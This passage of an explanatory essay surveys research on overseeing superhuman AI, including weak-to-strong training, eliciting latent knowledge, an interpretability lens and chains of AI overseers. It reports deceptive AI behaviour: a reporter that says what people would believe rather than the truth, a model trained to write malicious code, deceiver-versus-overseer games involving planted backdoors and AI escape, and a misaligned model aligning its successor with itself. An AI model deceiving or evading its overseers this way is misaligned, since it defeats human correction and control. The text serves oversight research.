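| Critiques | Recognise a flaw once a model points it out | A skill gap in trained perception |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judge each helper's work and combine the reports | A skill gap in judging the whole, when each part looks fine |
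| Debate | Settle the last claim in dispute and accept what follows from it | An information gap with no source she can trust, or a concept gap in the last claim |
| Amplification and HCH | Split a question into easier ones and combine the answers | A skill gap that rests on intuition, or a concept gap that no copy of her can close |
| Prover-estimator debate | Judge the last subclaim correctly | The same gaps as in debate; it also rejects knowledge with no stable breakdown |
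| Debate safety case | Avoid systematic errors, and be predictable enough for a model to imitate | Any gap that leads most judges to the same mistake |

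## Methods that draw out what the model already knows

Elicitation means getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has. Unlike debate and amplification, which need a person who can judge at least one step of an argument, it doesn't require anyone to follow the model's reasoning. Similarly, a patient can ask her doctor whether a lump is dangerous without asking how the doctor can tell, but she then depends on the doctor's honesty. Developers have to train an AI system to be honest, often on questions whose answers they don't know.

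### Learning from a worse teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a teacher that often gets it wrong. The team, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human overseer. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
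2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They called the third score the ceiling. Their measure of success has the same form as the share of the gap that assisted novices recover, with the ceiling in place of the experts' score:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

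If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, then the large model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50% of the gap. Recovering 0% would mean the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% would mean the small model's mistakes did no harm.

A student model can outperform its only teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no simple pattern. Suppose a small model labels 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 300 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the true rule still matches 700 labels, and probably no other simple rule matches more. A student that already understands what praise looks like may well learn the true rule and get nearly every review right. But if all 300 mistakes are sarcastic reviews that the small model took literally, the rule "take every review literally" matches all 1,000 labels,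 and a student that learns it will repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | With the technique that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% across the widest gap, up from about 25% |
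| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the weakest teachers, over 40% across some small gaps | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more |

On the language questions, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. For chess, they used the small model to train a slightly larger one, which was then used to train a larger one still. For the chatbot answers, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. No technique helped consistently on all three tasks.

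The worst results came on predicting human preferences. This task was the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

They could calculate these percentages only because they had the correct answers. They also checked their methods against those answers many times during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Developers of a superhuman system would have no correct answers to help them find the ceiling, choose between techniques or notice that one had failed.

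### What the student must already know

The method assumes that the strong model already represents the concept its supervisor wants and can easily learn to apply it. The weak labels then only have to indicate which concept that is, which they can do even if some of them are wrong.

Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, to look for the correct answers inside the student. On some of the language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels was right 72% of the time, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. The researchers then trained the model on the weak labels and fitted a new probe with correct labels. This probe was right 78% of the time, so training on the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find. However, the researchers still needed correct labels to fit the probe.

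Training the student for too long can also make it less accurate. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every example once, seemingly because it learned the intended concept first and the teacher's mistakes afterwards. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap compared with training to the end, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers.

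More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues suspect that this will not hold for human teachers. Their large models were not trained to imitate small ones, but a model trained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people will say. It may therefore learn human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes.

### Help from human writing

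Burns and colleagues also point out that the strong models may already have learned many of the tasks from human writing. One set of tasks is made up of simple science questions, and GPT-4's training text very probably includes similar questions with answers, for instance from online forums. The model would then have seen good human answers before it received any labels from a weak teacher. On many of the tasks, showing the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them further, which suggests that this knowledge was not hard to draw out.

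A model might gain a superhuman ability without learning from any such examples. For instance, a model that learned to design proteins by trial and error could be excellent at judging which designs will work, though no person has written down how to tell. Burns and colleagues expect abilities like this to be harder to elicit, and say their results may therefore be too optimistic.

They tried to test this once, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had learned from pictures alone, without any labels. These models did significantly better than AlexNet. So weak labels can bring out a model's ability at a task even if it hasn't seen people perform it. But AlexNet sorts pictures into categories that people chose, such as breeds of dog, and the differences between them are visible in the pictures. A model might learn those differences much more easily than a distinction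 that matters to people but has no obvious pattern in the data.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Overseers might avoid unreliable labels by judging only the cases they understand. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this with competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The training data included solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

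Besides training a model to solve easy problems, the researchers trained a second model, the evaluator, to judge whether solutions to easy problems were correct, in some versions step by step. They then used the evaluator to score attempts at problems of every difficulty. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than finding one, so the ability to judge might carry over to hard problems better than the ability to solve them.

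A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of 500 test problems when the evaluator's scores helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each. Models of the same size that had also trained only on easy problems, but had no evaluator, gave the most common answer from 256 attempts and solved 43% or 46%, depending on the training data. The evaluator therefore seems to have helped, although the extra attempts may explain part of the difference. In another experiment, the evaluator guided further training of a smaller model, which then did better than models trained without an evaluator on answers at all five difficulty levels.

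The test covers all five levels, and if its mix matches that of the full collection, almost half of its problems are easy. The hard problems also share a standard of correctness with the easy ones. Dividing both sides of an equation by zero, for example, is a mistake at level 1 and at level 5, so the evaluator had to apply a familiar standard to longer and more intricate work. The models had also trained on human mathematical writing, and the worked solutions to easy problems came mostly from stronger AI models, so human writing may have helped here as well.

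Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests training systems on subjects that are as hard as the ones developers care about but easier for people to evaluate. His tentative example is designing secure cryptography, which may be as hard as making advanced AI safe. People may be better at judging cryptography only because they have worked on it for longer. A system trained on cryptography would need to carry good habits into another subject of similar difficulty, which he guesses is easier than carrying them into harder problems. He expects developers will eventually need to do both.

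Ansh also sees weak-to-strong training as complementary to methods such as debate, since it makes better use of a weak teacher while they make the teacher stronger. To combine them, an overseer could read a model's critiques of pairs of answers, say which answer she prefers and how sure she is, and pass on only her confident judgements for training. But he doesn't see how developers could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong training if a model is deliberately working against them. Such a model could recognise which subjects people can check and behave well only on those.

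### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is about the difference between what a model knows and what it tells people. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through possible sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

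Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets him take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, and the two videos look the same. Yet the predictor must in some sense "know" about the fake, because it correctly predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the real one was gone.

The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there. Her engineers could add a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. They could train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also tells the truth in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

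- The direct translator finds the facts in the predictor's internal state and puts them into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports where it is.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and says that.

In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If the labelers make even a few mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

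In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a student that copied its teacher's errors was making the simulator's mistake. Their students largely avoided it on language questions, so the simulator isn't inevitable. Christiano and colleagues, however, want a method that works in the worst case. They reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with no time to replace it.

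### Teaching people what the predictor knows

The obvious response is to find harder training cases, where a simulator would give wrong answers. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues and then record what happened. Perhaps the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and she uses one that her colleagues miss because they check only three others. A reporter that copied her colleagues' answers would score badly, but one that simulated a tireless colleague who checked all 100 would get full marks. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

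Christiano and colleagues next consider using AI assistants to teach people that physics, assuming for the sake of argument that debate or amplification has made the assistants honest. The assistants would help people run experiments and learn new ideas, and people who understood more could label more of the difficult cases correctly.

Their counterexample is that training might find knowledge more efficiently than science can. Training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could understand the result. Science, even when AI automates it, has to produce ideas that people can understand. They compare a future version of AlphaFold with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might well cost much more to train.

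Suppose a company can train the vault's predictor for $100 million, but assistants that can teach people everything it knows would cost $10 billion. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the original cost, because otherwise a competitor could leave out the assistants and build the more dangerous system. If the company spent only $10 million on assistants, people would learn only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter could then simulate these better-informed people and still be wrong about everything they hadn't been taught.

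Nobody has shown that the effort required would differ so much. Chess and Go players have learned part of the knowledge encoded in stronger programs, but no one has measured how much effort it would take to teach them the rest.

In the third proposal, people skip the scientific work and directly adopt the predictor's way of seeing the world. A search would look for the change to a person's picture of the world that let her make the best predictions. She could then use the changed picture to label the difficult cases.

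Even if such a search worked, it could leave a concept gap, because the most accurate picture of the world might not include diamonds or robbers. It might describe only atoms, or regularities that no human has a name for. Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether she had been robbed.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this limit is necessarily final. They compare the situation to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code, but with the code running, they might find the part that corresponds to a diamond within a few years, and the match might then seem obvious. They could not yet say how anyone would confirm that a match was right.

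### Telling two reporters apart by how they work

Training might instead favour the translator based on how it reaches its answers. A human simulator has to model a whole person, while a translator needs only a sort of dictionary, so engineers could penalise complicated reporters. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows more sophisticated, while the model of the person stays the same size, so beyond some point the penalty would favour the simulator.

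Engineers could also penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final results. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond leaves the room, whereas a simulator also needs the predictor's result for what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, a simulator can predict that nobody will believe there has been a theft, before the predictor has worked out whether there will be one.

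The research group later held a contest for better ideas. One family of proposals tested whether a reporter was useful for predicting people, since a reporter that simulates people should be. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, training might produce a simulator too scrambled to help with such predictions, and the test could not distinguish it from a translator.

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would. An engineer might reasonably use several imperfect penalties together if she had evidence that they usually worked.

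### What good feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the central worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same measurements, so they can reward correct answers about rain, but they can't base a reward on whether it was sunny because they have no measurement of sunshine.

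One system might give its own best estimate of the sunshine, while another says whatever the developers would judge to be true. If both always receive the same rewards in training, the rewards can't favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

The theorem shows that labelling alone, however careful, cannot guarantee an honest system. It leaves open whether such training would produce one nine times in ten or almost never, and it doesn't cover methods that examine how a system works inside. More accurate labels would remove the simulator's reward for copying human mistakes, but they would not distinguish it from the translator on questions that both answer correctly.

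The paper distinguishes two reasons why a system might know something that its questioner doesn't. The first is an information gap. In 1846 the astronomer Johann Galle could see Neptune through his telescope, while others could only infer that the planet was there. The second is a skill gap. A drone sends its operator all its laser scanner readings, but to her they are a meaningless cloud of points, and sending more would not help.

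Christiano had written about the broader difficulty in his 2020 essay "Inaccessible Information". As the Alignment Newsletter summarises it, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on something they can check also provides it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict what will happen in a day might also correctly predict what will happen in a month. All other information, such as what another person is thinking, is inaccessible.

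On this definition, whether information is accessible depends partly on how a model generalises. Burns and colleagues' strong student made some information accessible when it correctly answered questions that its teacher had got wrong. The reporter in the vault would do the same if it turned out to be a translator, although the owner might have no way of knowing that it had.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world where people have invented machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. They train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions. They can ask where Mars will be next month and check the answer by observing it. But if the network has learned something like gravity, they have no way to ask about it, because they don't yet have the concept.

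### Words that the model is ready to say

Rewarding answers can't guarantee honesty, so an overseer would like to read what the model knows directly from its internals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to read some of this knowledge.

Like AlphaZero's network, a language model works in layers, with a long list of numbers at each layer for every word or piece of a word. The researchers wanted to know which words the numbers in a middle layer make the model inclined to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

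J = average of ( change in final numbers / change in middle numbers )

over many positions in 1,000 sample texts. If raising one middle number by 0.1 typically raises one of the final numbers by 0.3, the corresponding entry in J is 3. To read a particular thought, they multiply the middle numbers by J and then use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words give a rough description of what the model is ready to talk about. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

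A thought about France might make the model say "Paris" in one text and "euro" in another. Averaging over many texts tends to cancel out those particular uses and leave the general tendency to mention France.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens can therefore reveal some of what a model doesn't say, including intentions an overseer would want to know about.

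The lens can read only the patterns that the researchers call the J-space, and most of the features that the model represents lie outside it. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its more advanced abilities. The content that a model can put into words therefore seems especially important for complex reasoning, which is good news for overseers. But much automatic processing never takes that form, and it might include a model's equivalent of a chick sexer's quick glance.

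The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the findings with one of the researchers while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as a reportable part of the model's middle layers. "Reportable" means that the model can put the content into words, though it may not do so honestly when asked.

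The lens doesn't solve the problem of the vault either. It produces a list of words rather than a sentence, so "diamond" and "safe" might appear because the diamond is safe or because the model expects the owner to think so. Gurnee and colleagues also found that training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted filled its J-space with words such as "honest" and improved its behaviour even when nobody interrupted it. This suggests that training can change what the lens shows. If developers penalised a model every time "trick" appeared, they might remove the intention or only teach the model to represent it in a way the lens can't read.

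### A question and an answer in human terms

The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases, but those phrases still consist of existing words. If a model used a concept that people have no word for, the lens might show a few loosely related words, which the overseer could easily mistake for noise.

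The training methods depend on human concepts too. Weak-to-strong training requires someone who knows what the labels are for, even if she often applies them wrongly. For easy-to-hard training, she must reliably judge the easy cases and know which ones they are. The vault's owner needs a question with a clear meaning, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

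This is still far easier for her than understanding the system's reasons. When chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they wanted to know whether the new gases were poisonous or flammable. An honest system that understood atmospheric chemistry would have said, correctly, that they were neither. If someone had asked what people would most regret about the gases in 60 years, it could have replied that they would let more of the sun's harmful rays reach the ground, causing more skin cancer. She would have understood that answer without knowing any of the chemistry, which scientists did not work out until the 1970s.

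She would have had to think to ask the broader question and been able to recognise the harm. If a system predicted a loss that people had no concept of, she might not understand even an honest answer.

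## Whether anything changes at the limit of human expertise

Researchers have tested nearly all of these oversight methods on questions that some person could answer. If that helped the methods to work, their results may not apply to a system that outperforms everyone. The argument that they do not apply has four steps:

1. In the experiments, other people hold the knowledge that the novices lack and could teach it to them.
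2. The methods succeed partly for that reason.
3. A superhuman system will often be ahead in ways that nobody could teach.
4. Success with novices therefore does not carry over to superhuman systems.

The claim that other people could teach the novices applies best to debates about a hidden story, since a judge could have closed that gap with half an hour's reading. It applies less well to professional expertise, because no volunteer can become a doctor during a session, so medical knowledge is as far out of her reach as knowledge that no human has. A volunteer who can still oversee a model's medical advice is doing something close to what people would need to do with a superhuman system.

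It is also unclear how often a superhuman system's lead would be impossible to teach. A system might be ahead because it had read every paper in 20 fields and noticed that a method from one solves a problem in another. A specialist could probably follow that in an afternoon. The chess champions who studied AlphaZero's moves also seem to have learned some of its ideas quickly. But an overseer may still be in serious trouble even if only one decision in 20 depends on something nobody could teach her, particularly if she can't tell which one.

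Even if the first three steps are right, they show only that the evidence from novices is weaker than it looks. The methods might still work with superhuman systems for some other reason, even though nobody has tested them on such systems.

The argument depends most on the claim that the methods succeed because the knowledge is teachable. Every experiment differs in many ways from the situation it represents, and most of those differences don't matter, just as a bridge that can carry red lorries can carry green ones. Teachability matters only if it helped the methods succeed, most obviously by letting novices learn. Bowman and colleagues' participants showed little sign of learning, since they were hardly more accurate in the second half of their questions than in the first. If novices can reach the right verdict without learning what experts know, it may not matter whether any experts exist.

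### What the novices already knew

If the novices didn't learn much, something else must explain why they did better with an assistant. *Confirmation bias* suggests that they already knew things the assistant did not. It reanalyses Bowman and colleagues' exam questions and finds that participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant, a pattern that also appeared in a replication. Some participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer when they didn't.

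That strategy alone could produce the whole improvement. Participants working alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options, which is what someone would score if she knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If she accepted the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and the assistant was right 57.2% of the time, she would get 43% right from her own knowledge and about 33% from the assistant, or 76% in total. Participants with the assistant scored 75.4%.

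The close match is partly luck, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard, and that overlap would make the strategy less effective. People may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, so the long conversations might not have caused the wrong answers. But the calculation shows that a large improvement doesn't require anyone to notice the model's mistakes.

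The same calculation predicts 72% on the timed stories, but participants scored 76.8%, so they may have contributed more than their own answers. In one session, the assistant quoted a passage to support its answer, and the participant noticed that the passage supported a different answer. She was a better reader than the model, an advantage people had in 2022 and have less of now.

Success with novices may also fail to carry over to the limit of human expertise because it may have come from what people knew and the model didn't. If so, it will shrink as models improve, whether or not the rest of the model's knowledge is teachable. *Confirmation bias* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. People and system together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the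 system was better. The review covers ordinary collaboration rather than methods designed for oversight, but it suggests that an overseer with no knowledge of her own to add needs a very good method.

One encouraging result from the paper's own experiments is that reading a model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though not overall. In the other study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

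### Cotra's case for continuity

When Cotra proposed sandwiching, she also considered what would happen once no human could grade the results. She saw "no particular reason" for a successful method to stop working as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. She made this conditional on researchers keeping the experts' knowledge out of the tools that help the novices, and on similar tools working across several subjects and levels of human ability.

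Suppose a method lets schoolchildren oversee a model as well as undergraduates would, undergraduates as well as people with doctorates would, and people with doctorates as well as the leading specialists would, without any group using the knowledge of the group above it. The next step, past the leading specialists, looks much like the earlier ones. Overtaking the last human expert also doesn't in itself change a model. If the only person who knew more than a model about a rare disease died, the same model would become superhuman on that disease, and a method that worked on it before should still work.

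No experiment has met Cotra's conditions. Bowman and colleagues' trial covered two tasks and did not compare people of different skill levels. Keeping expert knowledge out of the tools is also difficult, since the training data for the model in the rare-disease example would already include the specialist's articles.

In comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, said that success might depend on other conditions that researchers hadn't noticed. The AI in an experiment may not yet be able to model human psychology in detail, its training may have put little pressure on it to find answers that people like, and it may not be clever enough to change the circumstances in which people use it. Any of these could stop being true as models improve. Yudkowsky did not think the experiments were useless, but he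 wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a success.

### What runs out at the frontier

The help that the novices get from human expertise on a subject weakens Cotra's argument. They get several kinds of help without ever meeting an expert, and much of it would disappear with a superhuman system.

A model can repeat explanations that people have already written for learners, including warnings about what students usually misunderstand. New discoveries seldom come with explanations that clear. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 20 equations in 1865, and about 20 years later Oliver Heaviside reduced them to the four that students learn today. If a model had just discovered something, its overseer might have to work from a similarly unsimplified version.

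She would be much better off if the model could also do Heaviside's work. A model may have learned from millions of textbook pages how to explain things in general. If so, it could write a good explanation of its own discovery within minutes. Or it may mostly be repeating particular explanations that people wrote. Experiments on subjects that already have textbooks can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because the model would produce the same helpful paragraph either way.

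Subjects that people know well also have a settled vocabulary. If two models debate a contract, a judge can look up "indemnity" in a legal dictionary that neither of them wrote. Doctors largely agree on what counts as good advice and which terms to use when giving it. A system with a new concept would have to invent a word for it, and the judge could learn what the word means only from that system and others like it.

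Teachers also know from experience which ideas students need first, which examples help and how to find out whether a student has understood. Checking understanding may be the hardest of these to replace. A medical student who thinks she understands heart failure can take an exam that someone else has written and marked. In a subject that only one AI system understood, that system would have to write the exam, and an overseer who passed might have learned only to agree with it.

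Of the oversight methods, cross-questioning relies least on this help. Debate needs at least the settled vocabulary, and an overseer who uses the model as a tutor needs all of the help.

The help also decreases gradually. If a model were slightly better than the best cardiologist, its answers would still mostly be in the language of cardiology, and the cardiologist could probably work out why an answer was right once she had seen it. If a system were far better than the best humans, one of its discoveries might depend on ten earlier ones that nobody had absorbed, and an overseer would need all ten explained before she could follow the new one.

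Cotra's claim covers only models slightly better than the best humans. She was "very unsure" how people would check whether far better models were doing their best to help.

### A chain of overseers

People might never have to oversee a system far beyond them if oversight passed along a chain of models, each slightly better than the last. People would oversee the first model, which would be slightly better than they are. Once they had good reason to trust it, it would oversee the next, and so on.

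In 2025 the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso compared having each AI model oversee the next to mathematical induction, in which someone proves a statement for the first number and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. He thought current models were aligned well enough to serve as the first case, and he cited Bowman and colleagues' trial as evidence that each model could oversee the next. The trial is weak evidence for this if the people in it contributed mainly what they already knew. Other defenders argue that the effort available for checking will grow along with the work that needs checking, because each new generation of AI can supply more of both.

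Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how well such a chain would do. They had up to 14 language models play against one another in four games, with one side trying to deceive and the other trying to prevent it. They gave every model a rating for each role, so that

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − O)/400))

where D is the deceiver's rating and O is the overseer's. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The plotted lines let them predict what would happen when the deceiver was much more capable than the overseer.

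| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success when the deceiver is 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 points means voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11. These predictions assume the best possible number of intermediate overseers, and they get worse as the gap widens. Debate appears to do far better than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while someone playing the other games at random would almost never win.

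The figures are rough. The strongest and weakest models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 lies outside their data. They told the models to deceive rather than training them to. They also tested only single rounds and calculated from those what a chain would do.

The more useful result may be a rule about when a chain of overseers helps. Suppose an overseer leads a deceiver of equal general ability by 1,000 points in a game, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. A deceiver 1,500 points more capable will then lead by 500, and the overseer will win only 5% of the time. With four models between the two, each overseer faces a system only 300 points more capable, keeps a lead of 700 and wins 98% of the time. The chance of winning all five rounds is 92%.

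But if the deceiver has the advantage at equal ability, a chain makes things worse. Suppose a deceiver has a 100-point lead over an equally capable overseer. A single overseer facing a deceiver 400 points more capable then wins 5% of the time. With one model added in between, the overseers must win two rounds at 15% each, and they win both only 2% of the time. Small steps therefore help when catching a deception is easier than carrying one out. In the experiments, more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the coding game, greater capability helped attackers more than inspectors, but mainly because the attackers' flawed programs worked as planned more often, since they did not hide the flaws any better.

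### How losses add up

A chain fails if any of its steps fails, so small risks accumulate. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance of success, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Engels and colleagues express the same risk as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. At 95% per step and one new generation every six months, the half-life is a little under seven years.

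These calculations assume that the steps fail independently, which may not be true. If the ten steps either all fail for the same reason or all succeed, the whole chain has a 95% chance of succeeding rather than 60%. But then no later overseer would catch an earlier one's mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI systems may share weights, data and training methods, which could make their errors more alike than those of different people.

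*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows on a small scale how a model can surpass its initial ability and how the process can go wrong. The model solves small problems, a rule combines the answers into an answer to a larger problem, and the model trains on the result. Over several rounds, models learned to solve problems that had been too hard for them. Weaker starting models stopped improving sooner, and errors in the answers to small problems carried over into the answers to larger ones.

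Combining small answers also produced mistakes even when each one was right. For example, a rule that adds the tens and units of 47 and 38 separately, without carrying, gets 75 instead of 85. Such errors stalled progress in long addition until the researchers filtered out the bad examples. Filtering worked less well when the model had to find the longest run of identical symbols. AAB and BBA each contain a run of two, but joining them makes a run of three. Throwing out such cases removed the errors but also left the model with no correct examples of longer runs, and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

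A chain of overseers could have the same weakness. Each model might pass on everything it had checked and still leave its successor unprepared for a danger that appears only at the next level of ability. A researcher can discover the missing carry by working out the right answer, but far enough along the chain, nobody would have a right answer to compare against.

### Doubts about the chain

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. But people can still check what these models do by reading the record, sometimes with another model's help when it is long. Once models' behaviour is beyond human understanding, he argues, people will have no reliable way to find out whether oversight has worked. He therefore wants methods that can keep improving without correct answers from humans, and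 hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will provide a separate check.

Hubinger supports having AI systems do much of the research on aligning their successors. When Garriga-Alonso proposed relying on this chain of systems, Hubinger agreed that it had a reasonable chance of working. His main fear is that a misaligned model somewhere in the chain would align its successor with itself. That model wouldn't need to be powerful enough to cause a disaster, because it could leave that to a later model.

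He also expects the steps to get bigger, because AI progress is exponential. Whether they do depends on the scale. Suppose successive models can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. The steps grow when measured in added hours, but stay the same when measured as ratios, because each model doubles the task length. Neither scale measures how hard it is for one model to oversee the next, which is what the defenders of the chain need to know.

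Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan more completely in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's greatest geniuses, so it would already be too dangerous to trust. Defenders reply that thousands of copies of a merely competent AI researcher might be enough, as long as people could trust them with projects lasting about a year. The chain could then start with a system whose work people could still largely check, but that would not let them determine whether a much later model had gone wrong.

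Little evidence bears directly on this disagreement, because few people have studied oversight across several generations of models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls for such studies to track whether explanations of a model's behaviour remain valid for its successors, and whether people can still review and stop those successors effectively.

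The defenders are right that a chain can turn one impossible task into several manageable ones. But the people at the start understand no more about the last model than they did before. They have to rely on the assessment of the model before it, which relied on the assessment of the one before that. They can test only the first link themselves, and a good result there is little evidence about the later links unless the method worked without help from human expertise.

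### Testing whether teachability matters

An experiment could test that by changing whether anyone could teach the missing knowledge while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Chess is a convenient subject. Researchers could choose two sets of ideas equally unfamiliar to club players, one that grandmasters know and books explain, and another extracted from AlphaZero that no human had described. Club players would then use the same oversight method, such as debate or cross-questioning, to judge moves based on both sets, and a strong chess program would grade their verdicts.

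If the players did equally well on both sets, the existence of human experts and their books would seem to make little difference, and the argument against the comparison would lose its main support. If they did much worse on the ideas nobody had described, oversight will probably be harder than the experiments with novices have made it look. The researchers would have to make sure that the two sets were equally hard for club players to judge without help, and that the assistant was equally good at playing both.

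Chess has a clear winner, so the result might not apply to medical advice or research. For those subjects, researchers could train two assistants to the same level of skill, but remove every explanation of the subject from one assistant's training text. That assistant would have to learn from raw records, such as patients' test results and outcomes, and then put what it had learned into words for the first time. Novices would oversee both assistants, and doctors would grade the results. The novices would then answer new questions alone. If only those who had learned some medicine had judged the advice well, their success depended on learning, and it might not continue with a system whose knowledge they could not learn.
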